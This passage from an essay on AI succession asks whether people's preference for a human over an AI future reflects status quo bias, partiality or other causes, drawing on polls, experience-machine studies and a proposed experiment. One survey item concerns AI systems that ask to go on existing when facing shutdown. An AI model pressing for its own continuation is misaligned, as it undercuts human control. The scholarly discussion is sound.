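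The Lion's *Poll* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 2,585 people in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Among people aged 18 to 29, 21 per cent supported eventual eligibility. Presumably, few of the 77 per cent would welcome AI as humanity's heir. But some might want AI to remain a tool because they think it can't be conscious, whereas the replacement case assumes that it is.

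In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults how acceptable they found a selection from 100 ways of using or treating AI. Thanking an AI assistant was the most acceptable. People also accepted shutting down systems that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing. They may not have believed the claim, or they may have believed it and put human control first. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to other minds, in which 71 per cent of Americans said sentient AIs deserve respect and 85 per cent said AIs should be subservient to humans. Together these answers suggest that many people would deny AIs equal standing even if they had feelings. That is some evidence of partiality, though denying AIs equal standing is different from objecting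 to them as humanity's successors.

Americans also don't seem to see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as positive. Teslo (2026) draws this conclusion in *Building an unpopular world* from a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 people. But a person could dislike those visions because of what they offer humans, without having any view about successors.

### The experience machine

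No published study appears to have swapped the default between humans and AI successors. The closest model is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. A person floating in a tank would have whatever experiences she liked and believe they were real. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse, and many philosophers took this to show that people care about more than how their lives feel. But readers assume they already live in the real world, so refusing also preserves the status quo.

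In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that, because of a mistake, they had spent their lives in a machine that simulated their experiences. They could leave, or they could stay and forget what they had learned. When he told them only that their real lives were quite different, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed. When he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed.

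If students had cared above all about living in the real world, nearly all of them would have left for Monaco. De Brigard suggests that people are attached to the life they have, whether it is real or not. Dan Weijers found in a 2014 paper that only about 16 per cent of his participants would enter Nozick's machine. The difference between 16 and 46 per cent is larger than the 17 points that separated the two defaults in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires, but the comparison is rough because different students read different stories.

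Several other things could have kept De Brigard's students in the machine:

- They knew almost nothing about the life outside, and ordinary caution favours a life one knows.
- Leaving meant giving up everyone they had ever loved, which a conservative about value would count as a good reason to stay.
- Staying required no change to anything, so a preference for inaction could have produced the same answer.
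- The prison made the real world worse in an obvious way, and that version says little about the status quo.

In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice. He asked participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in an experience machine and half outside it, so neither life was simply the current one. About 55 per cent thought the machine would be best for him.

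This is much higher than the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves, but Weijers changed more than the default. People may give more weight to happiness and accept more risk when they choose for a stranger. His participants also judged what would be best for one person, whereas a judge in the replacement case has to compare two populations. Still, both studies suggest that a preference for reality can look much stronger when reality is also the default. De Brigard's study also suggests that this preference does not disappear when the default changes, since 54 per cent chose to leave the machine without knowing what awaited them.

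### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A similar experiment on succession could change one thing at a time. Participants would read about another universe with a single habitable planet, where an automatic station can raise either humans or successors. The successors are conscious and live better lives than the humans would. The planet has room for only one population, and anyone already living there will live out a full life either way.

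In the first version, nobody lives on the planet yet. In the second, humans have lived there for thousands of years, and in the third, successors have. An overseer who belongs to neither group can press a button. For half of the participants in each version, the station will give the planet's future to humans unless she presses it, and for the other half, it will give the future to successors unless she does. Participants would say which future is better and, separately, whether the overseer should press the button.

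The table shows which future each explanation favours when it acts alone.

| Explanation | Nobody there yet | Humans there | Successors there | Does it matter which future requires the button? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial judgment of well-being | Successors | Successors | Successors | No |
| Status quo bias | Neither | Humans | Successors | No |
| Conservatism about value | Neither | Humans | Successors | No |
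| Partiality for humanity | Humans | Humans | Humans | No |
| Omission bias | Whichever needs no button | Whichever needs no button | Whichever needs no button | Yes |

Real answers would probably mix several of these. If 60 per cent of participants preferred the human future when nobody was there yet, 70 per cent when humans were there and 50 per cent when successors were there, already being in place would add about 10 points to a population's support. Most participants would still prefer humans without that advantage, so status quo bias would explain only a small part of the preference. If the figures were 30, 70 and 10 per cent, status quo bias would explain most of it.

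Omission bias should mainly affect answers to the question about the button. If the button also changed participants' answers about which future was better, they would probably be confusing the two questions.

By a rough calculation, the study would need about 130 people in each of its three versions to give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the second and third as large as the one in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many people.

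Status quo bias and conservatism about value predict the same switch, so these versions can't distinguish them. The researchers need another version in which what already exists has no value. They could describe two kinds of machine that feel nothing and do nothing anyone would miss, one of which already occupies the planet. Cohen's principle gives no reason to keep those machines, but status quo bias would still favour them. Other participants would choose between two equally happy conscious populations, one of which was already there. If being there first increased support for the machines as much as for the conscious beings, bias would be the better explanation. If it increased support only for the conscious beings, participants would be responding to the value of what exists, as conservatives recommend.

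Giving one population a longer history would not separate conservatism from longevity bias in the same way, because both can favour what is older. The researchers should also ask participants whether they see any value in the empty machines, because some may find it hard to believe that something could last for thousands of years and be worthless.

People who doubt that machines can be conscious would favour humans in every version, as would people who are partial to humans. To tell these explanations apart, some participants could read about biological successors instead of machines.

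Other beliefs could have a similar effect. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people who believed in an afterlife, and people who felt strongly that they mattered in the universe, were more likely to condemn uploading a mind to a computer. The reasons are unclear, but such people may also object to artificial successors. Eriksson and colleagues found that people's acceptance of a use of AI could be partly predicted from how unnatural they thought it was. Researchers could measure these beliefs and check whether people who don't hold them still prefer humans.

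Even with nobody on the imaginary planet, participants would still know that humans exist in the real world, so some attachment to the real status quo could be mistaken for partiality.

### Suspicion in the other direction

People who welcome successors may have biases of their own. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that belief in succession may spread because it relieves discomfort. Many people who build AI want to think of themselves as good but know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic. It is also sad to expect that machines will outdo human achievements, and frightening to expect that they will kill everyone. Believing that AI is humanity's worthy heir eases these feelings by letting builders see themselves as heroes and the future as good.

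On this account, people recombine existing ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, opposition to speciesism and faith in historical progress, and repeat the combinations that ease the tension. Nobody has to invent the belief for that purpose. Kulveit considers these views false and dangerous, but his main argument is about why they spread, and it would apply even if they were true.

This is a hypothesis, and Kulveit offers quotations from people who hold such views but no data on why they hold them. There is little data even on whether the views are spreading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that ideas of letting AI succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum, and cites Samuel's Vox article. The hypothesis also explains many beliefs besides support for succession. A worried engineer could tell herself that the risk is low, or that it is better for careful people to build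 AI first. Kulveit himself says that these justifications are popular and that belief in succession is less common.

A commenter on the post objects that one could write much the same about AI safety, and that it is bad form to diagnose opponents before answering them. Kulveit replies that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about belief in AI doom. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is wrong. Someone who suspects that loyalty to humanity has a disreputable cause can't reasonably refuse to consider what causes the opposite view.

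Kulveit says the discomfort grows as people get closer to advanced AI, both in time and in their social circles. On this account, people who work on AI should find succession more attractive than similar engineers elsewhere. A survey could check this, but any difference might arise because people who already like the idea are more likely to take such jobs. It would be better to question the same people before they join an AI company and again a few years later. Researchers could also ask AI workers to write about the harm their work might do, then let a random half write about what they are doing to prevent it. If belief in succession eases discomfort, it should appeal more to those who wrote only about the harm, because they had no other way to ease theirs.

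Kulveit also mentions that people habitually assume progress is good, because technology has mostly made people better off for several centuries. This is close to the progress bias Hofmann discusses. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a bias affects judgments about AI successors.

The experiment on the imaginary planet would detect a simple liking for novelty, because participants who had it would show the reverse of status quo bias. A bias towards technology would be harder to detect, because it would favour the successors in every version, as an impartial judgment of well-being would. To test for it, researchers could describe two populations as equally happy, kind and creative, but one as more technologically advanced. Participants who still thought that population's future better would be relying on something other than how well its members live.
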